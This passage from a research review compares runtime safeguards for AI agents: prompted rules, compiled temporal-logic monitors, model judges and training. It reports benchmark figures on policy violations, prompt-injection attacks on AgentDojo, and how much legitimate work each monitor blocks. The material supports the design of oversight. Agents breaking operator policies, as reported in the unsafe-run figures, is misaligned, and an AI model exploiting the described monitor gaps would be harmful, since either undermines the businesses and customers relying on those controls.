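With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, safety fell from 94% to 45% under prompted rules but stayed at 98% under compiled rules. Success under compiled rules fell from 90% to 68%, because a monitor that blocks bad actions doesn't make a weak agent better at its tasks.

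### Why the results differ

The agents in the two studies had very different baseline completion rates. Gemini finished 91% of SOPBench's permitted tasks without any rules, while the small models on τ-bench finished between 5% and 29% of theirs. An agent that can barely finish a task is unlikely to find another way to do it after its first attempt is blocked.

The rules also covered different shares of the violations. Xiao and colleagues compiled their contracts from the same public procedures that SOPBench uses to decide which tasks are allowed. Sah and colleagues' verifier did little to stop the violation that mattered most, so blocking a high share of the others couldn't make the runs safe.

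Feedback is a less complete explanation, since agents in both studies received reasons for rejections. But a message can name only the mistake, whereas ContrAgent's messages name the next permitted step where possible. Sah and colleagues conclude that a verifier should suggest a way to recover. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, give feedback as a likely reason why rule checks written in ordinary code didn't reduce success on any of their three benchmarks. With the checks, GPT-4o's success on airline tasks rose from 36% to 48% and GPT-5's from 68% to 70%, though neither gain was statistically significant. Success for an in-car assistant running on GPT-5 rose from 59% to 72%, a statistically significant gain.

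Enforcement can also raise the success rate because of how a benchmark scores tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that a forbidden action may corrupt the final state of the database, in which case the benchmark counts the task as a failure. Blocking the action leaves the agent a chance to succeed. The same effect may partly explain the modest gains in utility with Agent-C.

*NOMOS* compiles written policies into checks on tool calls. These checks raised the safe success rate on airline tasks from 32.4% to 47.6%. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the rate rose from 18.4% to 46.8%, or 117 of 250 runs. But that agent made only 28 changes to bookings across all 250 runs, so at least 89 of the 117 successes changed nothing. The right outcome in those runs was to leave the bookings alone, which a monitor can achieve by blocking nearly everything.

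On retail tasks, where agents more often have to change something, the rate rose from 41.0% to 47.8%. Even this gain depends on reading the policy as requiring a separate confirmation for each change. If one "yes" from the customer may cover several changes, the gain is only 0.7 points.

The layer blocks the most legitimate tasks when its rules can't distinguish legitimate actions from harmful ones. On AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden instructions, *NOMOS* reports that completion of legitimate tasks fell by up to 76 percentage points. For example, a customer may ask the agent to pay a bill whose account number appears only in the bill. A rule against paying accounts that the customer has neither named nor paid before blocks this payment as well as one requested by an attacker. *LogicGuard* avoids such losses by deleting rules that block too often, but a bank could hardly delete this one.

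The loss in finished tasks can also be moderate. In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026), a stricter rule layer raised the share of unsafe events it acted on from 67.1% to 94.8%, while task completion fell from 90.7% to 86.9%.

### Rules that no formula captures

Hong and colleagues also examined how many rules a program can enforce at all. They went through 126 requirements for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant, and judged that program code could enforce 93 of them (74%). Language models had written the medical requirements, and those were the hardest to enforce. The requirements that code couldn't enforce were of four kinds:

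- *style*, such as keeping a neutral tone
- *no invented information*, such as telling customers only what they or the tools have supplied
- *procedure*, such as asking for the customer's details before the trip's details
- *common sense*, such as offering compensation only after an explicit request

The procedure rule has the same form as the hospital robot's badge rule, so the order it requires is easy to write in LTL. The hard part is labelling, because a program would have to recognize from free text which details the agent is asking for. A designer can sometimes replace such a rule with a cruder one. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking compensation until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation", which a program can check but would frustrate most customers.

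Only five of the 93 enforceable requirements needed temporal logic or information-flow control, which tracks where data goes. Most needed only a check on the current call, such as whether the ticket belongs to the customer. This is a serious argument against building an LTL layer for a simple business agent. However, the count understates how many rules concern order. The researchers put confirmation before a cancellation, which is an ordering rule, in a separate category of simple confirmation checks. An ordering rule can also be enforced by checking current state if a database records the relevant history. For example, "no refund after the flight" needs no automaton if the database records that the passenger has flown.

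### What the alternatives need

The other safeguards need less preparation for a new environment than compiled rules do:

| Safeguard | What people supply for a new environment | Extra work while the agent runs | What it can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in prompt | the policy in English | a longer prompt | anything people can put into words |
| Model judge | the policy in English, and examples to test the judge on | usually a model call per checked action | the same, including vague terms |
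| Trained behaviour | often nothing, but local rules must still go in the prompt | none | general norms |
| Compiled rules | formulas, propositions, labels and assumptions | a fast program check | whatever the labels can express |

Prompted rules are the obvious place to start, since the company usually has the policy already. They are also useful alongside a monitor, because an agent that has read the rules can choose a permitted action the first time without being blocked. But Hong and colleagues note that removing enforced rules from the prompt shortens it and may help the model follow the remaining ones. They did not test this trade-off.

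Model judges are the natural choice for rules about tone, invented facts or harm, and a good judge can also beat compiled rules overall. On R-Judge, the set of 571 records of agent behaviour, ContrAgent had an F1 score of 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o and about 89% for people. AgentAuditor, a judge that uses a memory of earlier cases, scored higher than ContrAgent. On AgentDojo, a defence in which a language model removes unneeded tools let 6.8% of attacks on GPT-4o succeed, compared with 11.1% for ContrAgent's rules when they weren't mined from the attacks. The agent finished 71.8% of ordinary tasks with either defence.

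Language-model judges are slower than programmed checkers and make mistakes on plain facts. In *NOMOS*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed about 160 tool calls, a sample with many suspected violations, and disagreed with a programmed checker on 77. The records showed that the judge was wrong in 30 of these cases and the checker in three. Nearly all the others were differences of interpretation, such as what counts as a confirmation. A programmed checker applies one interpretation consistently, but a person still has to choose which one.

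Training needs the least work per environment and helps in situations nobody wrote a rule for. Dantas and colleagues cover approaches such as training a model on a written constitution and rewarding it for safe tool use in a sandbox. Better models break fewer rules. In Hong and colleagues' airline test, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut unsafe runs from 52% to 20%, with another 10% that the researchers couldn't classify. Current models probably do better. But training can't teach a model a refund limit that the company sets afterward, and no one can prove that a trained model will obey that limit.

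Enforcement also reduces task completion less with better models, since a monitor rarely interrupts an agent that rarely breaks rules. *NOMOS* found no loss of success on airline tasks where its checks never fired. Most companies would therefore benefit from using several safeguards together. Hong and colleagues recommend enforcing the most important rules in code wherever possible and using judges for critical rules that code can't enforce.

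### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues graded nine main claims from the 38 studies in their survey. They used GRADE, a scale from medicine that rates how likely a reported figure is to be close to the true one. Each claim started at "High" and dropped one level for each of these weaknesses in its evidence: poorly controlled or documented studies, conflicting results, unrealistic test conditions and too little data. Two claims ended at "Moderate" and seven at "Very Low", the lowest level.

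The two claims rated Moderate are that no agent scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark, and that over 90% of models' LTL translations are well formed. Neither is about whether enforcement works. The verifier tax is rated Very Low because it rests on one study of one benchmark. The claim that LTL enforcement achieves 100% compliance in closed domains is also rated Very Low. That seems a little harsh as a rating of the figure itself, which follows from the design if the formulas and labels are right, but it is reasonable as a rating of how well the result would carry over to real deployments.

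Even these grades may be too high. GRADE normally starts observational studies at "Low", and from there all nine claims would end at Very Low. The survey is also incomplete. One person did the original screening, and a later check with two colleagues found 11 relevant studies missing, one of which appeared after the search ended.

Most of the evidence also comes from short tasks. Dantas and colleagues report that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a large software task may take hundreds. A few systems described earlier ran for longer, including *LogicGuard* in Minecraft and the SafeTap shield, which ran for 1,000 control steps. But SafeTap could replace an unsafe movement itself, without waiting for a language model to find another plan.

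The longer a task is, the more likely the agent is to hit a block it can't recover from. Suppose a monitor blocks 5% of an agent's steps, and the agent recovers from four blocks in five. Each step then has a 1% chance of ending the task. If the steps are independent, about 74% of 30-step tasks would survive the monitor, but only 5% of 300-step tasks. For 74% of 300-step tasks to survive, the agent would have to recover from about 98% of blocks.
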